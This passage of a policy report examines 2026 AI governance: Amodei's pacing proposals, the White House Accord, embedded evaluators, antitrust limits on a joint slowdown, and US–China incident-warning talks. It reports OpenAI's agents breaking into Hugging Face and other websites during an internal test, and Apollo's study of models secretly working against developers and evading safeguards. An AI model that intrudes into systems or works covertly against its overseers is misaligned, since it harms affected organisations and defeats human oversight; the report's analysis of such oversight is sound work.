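- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company admits an outside team on a continuing basis. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares the team to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
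- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei accepts that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

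Companies have so far committed only to the first of the three steps, embedded evaluators. Anthropic did so without waiting for others, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. These are public promises, so a company that breaks one risks its reputation but not a fine. The other two steps will not bind anyone until companies or governments negotiate limits, and Trump has so far rejected a slowdown.

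The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticised an earlier essay by Amodei for stopping at an alliance of democracies. His third step partly addresses this criticism. But the institute also wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set the standards for testing, and Amodei's plan gives them no such role.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

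The one-page text describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent board members receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

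Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a signatory could break its promise to hire an auditor without legal penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. One company could invite a demanding team for a year, another could hire a friendly consultant for a week, and both could say they had complied. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could make the audits more consistent, and the text leaves room for turning the measures into law later. In remarks quoted in ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, Trump seemed content with what he called "tremendous self-policing".

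### What embedded evaluators can see, publish and stop

In its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied on interviews with key employees, written answers and internal documents that the company chose to share. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under a new arrangement, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

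METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, and METR may then object publicly without revealing the redacted material. The right to object is useful but limited, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic shows. Readers learned of the heavy redactions but couldn't see the evidence behind them.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is developing three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at this level while it reviews the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions, but only METR has employee-like access.

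On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

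These are worthwhile questions, but Apollo's staff will have less access than an employee would. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they will spend four months inside OpenAI, which chooses whom they may interview and can withhold information to protect security or trade secrets. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but researchers with no part in that dispute make similar complaints. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news about a manager might reasonably stay silent.

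OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme plausibly meets the White House Accord but not Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to let assessors in.

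More time on site should help. METR staff and another researcher spent six days in total on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. They warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

None of the reported terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or block a release. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and, after any redactions, the public, but must rely on others to act.

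### Who pays the evaluators

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative website Hot Air, claims that the regulation Amodei proposes would depend on institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors, its founders' families and the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and many work on AI risk or donate to efforts to reduce it. The claim matters because an auditor who depends on a company has a reason to be lenient with it.

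The evaluators' own documents support part of this. In the older post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR disclosed that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it non-public access and free computing credits. METR also has an indirect family tie to Anthropic. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, which then housed METR's team. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister.

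Past grants and credits do not amount to control over METR. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, much more than those early grants provided, although the total doesn't show how independent the donors are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess and not depending on it financially. METR has told readers about Anthropic's redactions, which is some evidence that it can resist pressure.

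It is still unclear who pays the embedded teams' salaries and computing costs. The companies also choose their evaluators, which gives a team that wants to be invited back a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company pays it nothing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. A regulator that assigned evaluators and paid them from a levy on all laboratories would reduce this incentive more than such rules do.

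### A speed limit in law

In his November sequel Amodei turned from promises to legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
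2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable new model does no work on its successors for 60 to 90 days, except for safety research. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no values for the thresholds.

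Under this law, a bad finding would finally have consequences. The law would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

The waiting period limits how often a new AI model can help build the next one. If each model must wait W days before helping, there can be at most 365/W such cycles a year. A 90-day wait allows about four, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait 26. Since training a model also takes time, the 14-day wait probably changes little at present. The exemption for safety research could weaken even the longer wait, because a tool that helps researchers find flaws in a model may also help them improve it.

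Anthropic has taken other steps that Amodei presents as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, plans to move or add more than 100 others, and found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. It will extend the six-week training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a report hostile to the plan.

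Other laboratories have taken longer to change their pace. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it announced its assessors. Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, although Google had supported Amodei's call. These releases show that the endorsements have required little of the companies, though they don't break any promises, because supporting a joint slowdown doesn't oblige a company to slow down alone.

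### When a slowdown becomes a cartel

Rivals who agree to produce less usually break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, courts normally condemn the deal without asking whether it had benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the gains.

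If Anthropic delays a model on its own, there is no agreement and therefore no cartel. If six laboratories adopt the same test for biological risks and each decides what to do with its results, they are setting a standard, which courts usually treat more leniently than a cartel. If the six agree that nobody will release a new model before June, they are limiting output. Customers would have to keep using older models, and the laboratories could keep charging for them without competition from a better rival product.

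A safety motive may not protect the laboratories from antitrust law. In 1978 an association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. A laboratory could argue that its case is different because a dangerous model harms people who never bought it, but relying on that argument would carry considerable risk.

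Alaga and Schuett suspect that separate agreements with a third party, such as an industry body, would avoid the problem, though they stress that they are not antitrust experts. They may be too optimistic, because American courts have found conspiracies among competitors who coordinated through a middleman, such as the book publishers who made similar deals with Apple over e-book prices. An auditor who tells every laboratory to stop because one has failed a test might look like such a middleman. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the auditor had no stake in the market, and if the pause covered only the dangerous capability and ended as soon as the evidence allowed.

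Government action is legally safer than an agreement among the companies. Companies may lobby together for a rule that they could not lawfully agree to among themselves, and a company that obeys a regulator's order is not joining a cartel. Congress could also pass a limited exemption from antitrust law, and Alaga and Schuett note precedents in other industries. The White House Accord cannot provide an exemption, because a voluntary agreement does not suspend a statute. Its signatories can discuss testing methods at their regular meetings, but they would be unwise to discuss release dates.

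### Self-interest, incumbents and weak rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He doubts that the companies can restrain themselves, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to go public. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also criticizes the comparison with banks, arguing that bank supervisors are effective because serious government penalties back them up, while METR has no such backing.

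Amodei largely concedes the point in his sequel. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Karpf's objection therefore applies fully to the voluntary arrangements but much less to the proposed law. Congress has not passed that law, however, and Anthropic went public in the meantime.

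Other critics expect a law to help the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, told followers that laboratories with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out, as Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei would address this by exempting smaller companies. This would spare a firm like Argil the paperwork, but a newcomer would face the full rules just as it became a serious competitor. However, a slower frontier would also give competitors time to catch up, which an incumbent would not normally want. How much the law would protect incumbents depends on details that Amodei leaves open, especially where the thresholds lie and who sets them.

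Le Pogam's other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. A regulator that can block training runs could use that power to punish a company that had annoyed the president. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a defined administrative process, and the right to challenge them in court would matter just as much.

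Mowshowitz thinks the proposals are too weak. He supports risk reports and outside tests but sees no "teeth" in them, because an unwilling company could satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. He accuses Anthropic itself of writing one safety framework for California's law and keeping a different one for its real decisions. Amodei's proposed power to block models partly answers this objection, because a regulator could reject a poor report if its staff could recognise one.

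Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might get ahead, which would not apply in that case. His other reasons for not pausing are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. The whole case for pacing instead of stopping depends on that belief, but Mowshowitz finds no argument for it in the essay.

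Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, makes a similar complaint about the July letter. He likens it to engineers calling a bridge promising while disagreeing over whether its chance of collapse is 2–20% or above 90%. Mowshowitz replies that blunter language would have cost signatures. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

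Some researchers think the laboratories exaggerate the danger. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl dismisses talk of recursive self-improvement as a "hype train". METR later found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, which weakens this view but doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

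### The public's voice in the plan

Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that pacing would give it more time to deliberate. He doesn't propose a place for that deliberation or a requirement that laboratories respond to it. Evaluators report to the company and to readers, and an agency would set the thresholds. A resident who objects to the risk, or to a nearby data centre, would have to go through elected representatives.

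The plan does give the public some indirect power. Published assessments give voters and legislators facts they could not get otherwise. Amodei also opposes weakening liability law, so that people harmed by a careless company could still sue it even if it had followed the safety rules. He wants federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas. This would give states more freedom than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, which would have let federal law override state law on the specific safety matters it covered.

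Alaga and Schuett came closer to giving outsiders a direct role. Under their voluntary version, a developer would publish its test results before releasing a model, and anyone could raise concerns during a "public commentary period". They were thinking mainly of AI researchers and worried that politics might dominate the debate. A hospital or a school district could use the period to describe what a failure would do to the people it serves, but the developer would still decide whether to listen.

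## The United States–China talks on AI risk

Any global slowdown would depend on the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to hold talks on AI risks. These promises are much narrower than a limit on training. Two months later, as their presidents prepared to meet again in Shenzhen, the warning channel still wasn't working.

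### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GCSP, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

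Xi visited Washington for three days in late September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that China's foreign ministry announced both in similar terms. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept using "AI".

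In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the planned dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

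Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall US–China relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When they asked what he meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

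Back at the White House the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", though in September he had been reluctant to add any. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he didn't explain what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

| Promise | Where it appears | What is still open |
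| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel | Both governments' written statements, September | What counts as an incident, who answers, when it starts |
| AI dialogue | Both governments' written statements, September | What the talks will produce |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | Chinese written statement, September | Its terms and date |
| Action plan for the relationship | Chinese written account, 19 November | What it will require on AI |
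| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Which methods, and who shares them |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Which decisions, and how much involvement |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks, 20 November | Almost everything |

The promises are at most politically binding. Neither government has announced a way to check that the other is keeping them or a penalty for breaking them.

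### Human control of military decisions

The promise about military decisions is potentially the most important in the table, but it is also among the most vaguely worded. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said in the interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version could cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. Neither version appears in a written statement, so it is unclear which one the presidents meant.

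The word "involved" is also vague, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved but may have no time to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI's advice unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He adds that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without them, negotiators would struggle to write a useful list of decisions to reserve for people.

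The understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but official accounts of their meeting included it. The new understanding is broader and less firm. Even a precise written version would be hard to verify, because each military keeps its command software secret and outsiders can't see whether a person really weighed the decision.

### What an incident channel needs

The case for a communication channel between the two governments is strongest when an AI accident could be mistaken for an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted in The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would assure the other that it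 had not ordered the intrusion.

In an emergency, the two countries would probably have to rely for now on a call between senior officials. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in the week of the Shenzhen summit that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but that it was not yet operational. A call between officials may settle a dispute that lasts for days, but it gives no instructions to a duty officer who sees an intrusion at night.

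The governments have to define an incident before the channel can work. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked before the summit whether the definition would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. GCSP's suggested list includes theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, serious loss of control and behaviour outside intended limits. The last category could cover many ordinary chatbot mistakes.

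A reporting threshold would keep such mistakes out of the channel. If the channel carried every recorded AI incident, it would receive over 20 a day at the OECD monitor's 2024 rate, making the few that mattered hard to find. A better test comes from an international convention on nuclear accidents, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, which requires a country to notify others when radioactive material may cross a border and affect their safety. An AI version could require a warning when an incident may affect critical services in the other country.

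Each government also needs an office that can send a warning without waiting for the president, and a deadline for sending it. GCSP proposes about 72 hours. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, but the company concluded only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. A 72-hour deadline counted from the attack would have passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to report, so the count would have to start when a company first has reason to suspect its own system. Even then, 72 hours would suit a full report better than a first warning, because an agent could do a lot of damage to a power grid in that time.

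Neither side will report much if doing so gives away secrets. A full account of how a model broke into a network would reveal the model's abilities and the weakness it used. The first message could therefore include only the time, the systems affected, the steps taken to contain the damage and a statement that the intrusion was accidental.

The receiver of a warning must also answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If the receiver had to acknowledge a warning within, say, an hour, the sender would at least know that someone had read it.

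The hardest part is making the message believable, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion from the United States is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. Suppose also that Washington would report a real accident 90% of the time and would falsely call a deliberate intrusion an accident with probability q. Once the message arrives, the probability that the intrusion was accidental is 0.9/(0.9 + q), which is 90% if q is 0.1 but still 50% if q is 0.9.

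Sharing computer logs that are hard to forge would lower q but reveal more secrets. Officials would have to agree in advance on what evidence is convincing enough to be worth disclosing.

### What each government learns from its own companies

In October 2026, the China researcher Lizzi Lee and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin wrote in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese companies were not providing the information the channel would need. A government can't pass on a warning that it never receives, and Lee and Hedlin argued that this problem was more urgent than the channel itself.

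In the United States, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have reporting laws, but the federal AI Incident Reporting Act and FRONTIER Act have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord requires no reports to regulators. The administration has created a Super Intelligence Force, which is designing ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents, but it is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations compulsory.

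The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is also short of money. Its budget is $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers. If the American centre spent its whole budget on testing those 59 models, it would have about $250,000 for each.

China has stronger powers over its companies. Lee and Hedlin report that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, recently required safety testing, controls on model behaviour and protection against loss of control. But the regulator shares responsibility for AI with the planning commission, two ministries and other bodies, and China has no central agency for AI safety. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's best model or inspect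 its internal logs.

GCSP views Chinese reporting more favourably, noting that the country's AI frameworks call for rapid notice of serious incidents. The two accounts are compatible, because a company may have a duty to report even if the officials who receive the report lack the skills to judge it or notice omissions. In the United States, many experts could assess a report, but no federal official can require one.

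Voluntary disclosure partly fills the gap. OpenAI published an account of the July attack without a federal order, but Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. A company has much less reason to disclose an incident that nobody outside has noticed. If a fault first appeared in a hospital or a city office, a report of it would have to pass through even more steps before reaching officials in Washington or Beijing.

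Lee and Hedlin want the United States to require testing of frontier models and to use outside auditors chosen and paid by an industry body or government agency. They want China to divide the work more clearly, with the Cyberspace Administration setting the reporting rules and technical bodies developing the tests. They also want it to give its testers enough computing power.

One proposal is to base decisions about open-weight releases on a framework from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full. It releases a yellow model in stages, gives access only to authorised researchers, or keeps the model on its own servers while testing continues. It holds back a red model until a review is complete. The zones could also help with incident reports, because a government would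 know which models could already be on computers the developer doesn't control. The scheme works only if testers can tell a red model from a yellow one before release.

These reforms would be useful even if the channel failed, because a government that learns quickly about a dangerous fault can still warn its own hospitals and power companies.

### Opposing views on rules and chips

The United States is cooperating to a limited extent but is determined to stay ahead. Trump, who rejects global regulation, told the Shenzhen summit that AI was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. If he is right, a rule that slowed American laboratories could make the United States less safe.

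Chip controls follow from the same view. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but warned that China would then make its own. Bessent says Chinese companies are already ordering few H200s while China develops its own chips, which he believes are many years behind. If both men are right, the controls hold China back now but will give Washington less leverage as Chinese chips improve.

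China's government says it wants to cooperate on safety and objects to American attempts to restrict its technology. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rules, Global Times reported. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China also has leverage because it has only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later in November.

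In his published remark on AI, Xi called for coordination and human control but did not propose pausing or slowing development. Beijing's response to the chip rules suggests that it would reject any slowdown that fell mainly on Chinese laboratories. It might still accept some restraint, since Lee and Hedlin report that Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

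The United States, which leads in AI, wants few international rules, while its rival China wants shared rules and free access to chips. Each position suits the country that holds it, but both arguments have some basis. Advanced chips do help Chinese laboratories build models that could threaten the United States, and Chinese officials have reason to doubt a partner that asks for trust on safety in the same week that it tightens export controls.

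### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November the American State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, an agreement with nine partners to protect the supply chains behind AI. The partners are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

The signatories promise to act together against "economic coercion, supply chain disruptions" and "non-market policies", a phrase American officials often use about China, according to VOA. The agreement concentrates on sensitive technology, including materials and knowledge as well as finished goods, and on infrastructure. The partners will work together to stop technology theft and smuggling that threaten national security, and will protect the ports, energy systems, communications and computer networks that AI supply chains depend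 on. The reported terms do not provide for inspections or for penalties against a signatory that does too little.

All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. The United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The State Department said at the time that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. It denied that the initiative was meant to isolate anyone.

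Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the San Francisco Declaration by saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and divisions along ideological lines. The grouping is less ideological than her description suggests, because it includes the Gulf states and India, which also have close economic ties with China. But a partnership against smuggling could make it easier to enforce American export controls, so Beijing has grounds to see the partnership as aimed at China.

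The partnership's signatories do not include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Both could cooperate with Washington in other ways, but the declaration alone does not secure the whole supply chain.

The declaration and the incident channel need not conflict, since two countries can try to keep technology from each other and still want warning of an accident that is about to hurt them. In practice, however, they compete for goodwill and for the attention of the same officials. The departments led by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio helped draft the November chip rules, and both men sat beside Trump when he met Xi.

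### Preparing guidelines and verification

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the dialogue to do more than prevent misunderstandings. In a report responding to the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter, it recommends that the United States use the talks to write joint guidelines for managing the risks of very rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

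IFP accepts that laboratories are automating more of their research, but thinks the effect on the speed of progress is uncertain. It therefore proposes an if-then rule rather than an immediate slowdown. Governments would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A laboratory that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. This rule could appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because a sceptic who expects no laboratory to reach a threshold loses little by agreeing to it.

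Choosing the threshold would be difficult. If it depended on the share of research that AI does without human direction, laboratories might count that share differently, and each would have a reason to report a figure just below the limit. American and Chinese testers would first need to agree on how to measure it, a technical task that the dialogue could handle without committing either country to a limit.

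IFP proposes starting work on verification before anyone signs an agreement. The Commerce Department's testing centre and industry would form a consortium to build prototypes, run hardware test sites and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two federal research agencies would fund further work, and philanthropists would pay for prizes. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing power without the other country's help. IFP wants the testing centre's budget raised to at least $84 million a year, more than five times its present level.

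Preparing this way makes sense because the chip checks in Belfield's plan are still untested. Without that preparation, if a crisis made both governments want a deal, they might spend years developing the equipment to check it. IFP's plan would leave them with useful tools and better-trained officials even if they never reached a deal.

But IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, to give the United States more time and leverage. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether the joint guidelines are another way to preserve the American lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the lead may help the talks, because Trump's confidence in it makes him more willing to approve them. That confidence could also make him less willing to accept limits, since a country that expects to win has more to lose by slowing down.

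### Whether a narrow agreement can grow

GCSP is hopeful about the talks because countries rarely begin with a complete system for governing a new technology. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they started with narrow measures and added others later. Nuclear arms control has a similar history. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972.

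The hotline came before the limits but may not have led to them. The superpowers also feared mutual destruction, and their satellites could count missile silos, while no equivalent method exists for measuring AI capabilities. Governments adopted the nuclear accident convention only after the Chernobyl explosion. Liao expects AI to follow this pattern, with repeated deadly mistakes until a catastrophe forces governments to reconsider their approach.

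An incident channel is easier to sustain than a limit on training because the sender often gains from using it. If an American model accidentally breaks into a Chinese port's computer systems, Washington wants Beijing to know that it was an accident, because silence could invite retaliation. A company that catches a dangerous model before it escapes has much less incentive to report it, since the report would embarrass the company and show a rival what its models can do. A limit on training is harder still to sustain because each side could gain by secretly breaking it. The channel could therefore work well for years without making a limit any more likely.

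It could still help with the practical side of a later agreement. Officials who have handled a few incidents together would share definitions and know whom to call, and might have some record of whether the other side told the truth. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship more durable.

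Whether the talks will last is a serious concern, because they depend so much on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" as long as both were in charge, but Trump's term ends in January 2029. China could also cut off the talks, as it did with several military and climate channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until November 2023. If an AI channel closed during a crisis over Taiwan, the two governments would be without it when they were most likely to mistake an accidental cyberattack for a deliberate one.

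Time may also be short. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to fully automate their research by 2028, while a simple METR model projects that AI will automate over 99% of research tasks in 2032. These forecasts are uncertain, and the companies have an interest in sounding advanced, but a repeat of the nine-year gap between the hotline and the first arms limits would be too slow on either estimate. Chan considers a grand bargain or arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

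Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The two governments cannot conclude a treaty by then, but they could name their duty officers, agree on a one-page warning form and rehearse how they would handle a false alarm. If they cannot take these steps, there is little reason to expect them to agree on inspections.

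## The New Delhi Declaration and the United Nations process

Most countries have no frontier laboratory and no place in the talks between the United States and China. They can discuss AI with both powers at a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 and through a newer United Nations process. Neither forum has authority over laboratories. The summits have focused increasingly on who gets to use AI, which matters more to a rural clinic than limits on training runs do.

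### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused on the dangers of frontier AI. Governments and companies agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release, and several countries soon founded AI safety institutes. In Seoul six months later, governments agreed to connect those institutes, and leading companies made voluntary safety commitments. One of these, according to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, was a promise not to release a model if its developer could not adequately reduce the risks.

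The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on sustainability, human rights and inclusion. The United States and Britain declined to sign its statement, Britain partly because it thought the text did not adequately address national security. India, the first host from the Global South, centered the February 2026 summit on practical uses of AI in farming, health care, education and government.

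Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration.

| Summit | Endorsers | References to AI safety | Emphasis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Dangers of frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
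| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | Public interest and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | Access and use |

Counting words is a crude method, especially as the New Delhi text has a passage on "secure and trusted AI" instead. That passage supports voluntary, industry-led measures but sets no test or threshold, and the word "risk" doesn't appear in the text either.

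A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the summit series had already lost much of its original safety purpose. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India are more positive. They think the New Delhi summit established the spread of AI's benefits as a proper aim of international cooperation, rather than something to consider once safety is settled.

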